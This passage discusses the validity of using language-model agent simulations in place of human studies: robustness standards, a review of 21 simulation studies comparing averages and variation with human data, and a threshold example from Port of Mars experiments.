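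When a simulation is used to choose which ideas to test on people, the human study corrects false alarms, but good ideas that the simulation screens out may never be tested. Some of Bin Tareaf's models, for example, would have screened out punishment. Also testing a few of the rejected ideas on people would show how often this happens.

Taillandier and colleagues warn that calling a study exploratory does not excuse it from scrutiny. They set four minimum standards:

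- The general pattern persists when researchers repeat the simulation with different random seeds and temperatures.
- It survives rewording of the instructions and personas.
- It appears in different families of models.
- The study ends with a proposition that researchers can test on people.

The leadership study meets the last of these, since anyone with enough players could test whether announcing a leader helps. It doesn't meet the third, because Slumbers and colleagues used a single model. Meeting all four would not show that people behave the same way, since different models may share training text and errors. But requiring all four would rule out many results that depend on one prompt or one model, and running more simulations costs little compared with recruiting people.

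Taillandier and colleagues consider language models most useful in educational games and similar settings, where a believable character matters more than an accurate one, but they think current methods do not support precise forecasts, such as predictions of election results. Corrected estimates are a partial exception because their validity comes from the human sample.

### Matching the tests to the question

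Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025 to examine how well researchers match their tests to their questions. They chose studies that appeared at leading AI conferences or were highly cited.

| What the studies did | Number |
|---|---|
| Made some comparison with human behaviour | 14 of 21 |
| Compared averages | 14 of those 14 |
| Examined how much behaviour varied | 9 of those 14 |
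| Found less variation than among people | 7 of those 9 |

Two of the 14 studies compared their results only with earlier literature, as Slumbers and colleagues did for their later experiments. So only 12 of the 21 had human data to compare with, either their own or from another source.

Whether a lack of variation matters depends on the question. Wu and colleagues suggest checking whether the simulation could still answer the question if every agent behaved like the average person. A study of whether a market can reach a stable price might still work, but a study of polarisation could not, because identical people can't be polarised. Nine of the 21 studies addressed questions that clearly required variation, but only four of those nine checked both averages and variation.

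The sample is small, and classifying the studies required judgement. Wu and colleagues included one of their own earlier studies and were arguing for stricter limits on simulation. They still found that most researchers were fairly careful in their claims. In 18 of the studies, the claims were about general patterns in group behaviour, without precise numbers.

The check gives different results for two of the Port of Mars experiments. One asks whether a team meeting raises average health spending, so comparing average spending in human games with and without a meeting would provide much of the evidence needed. The other asks whether a group survives, which depends on a threshold, so matching the average is not enough. Suppose a port needs 100 blocks, and half of the human groups contribute 80 while the other half contribute 130. Their average is 105, and half of them survive. If every simulated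 group contributes 105, the simulation matches the human average, but all of its groups survive.
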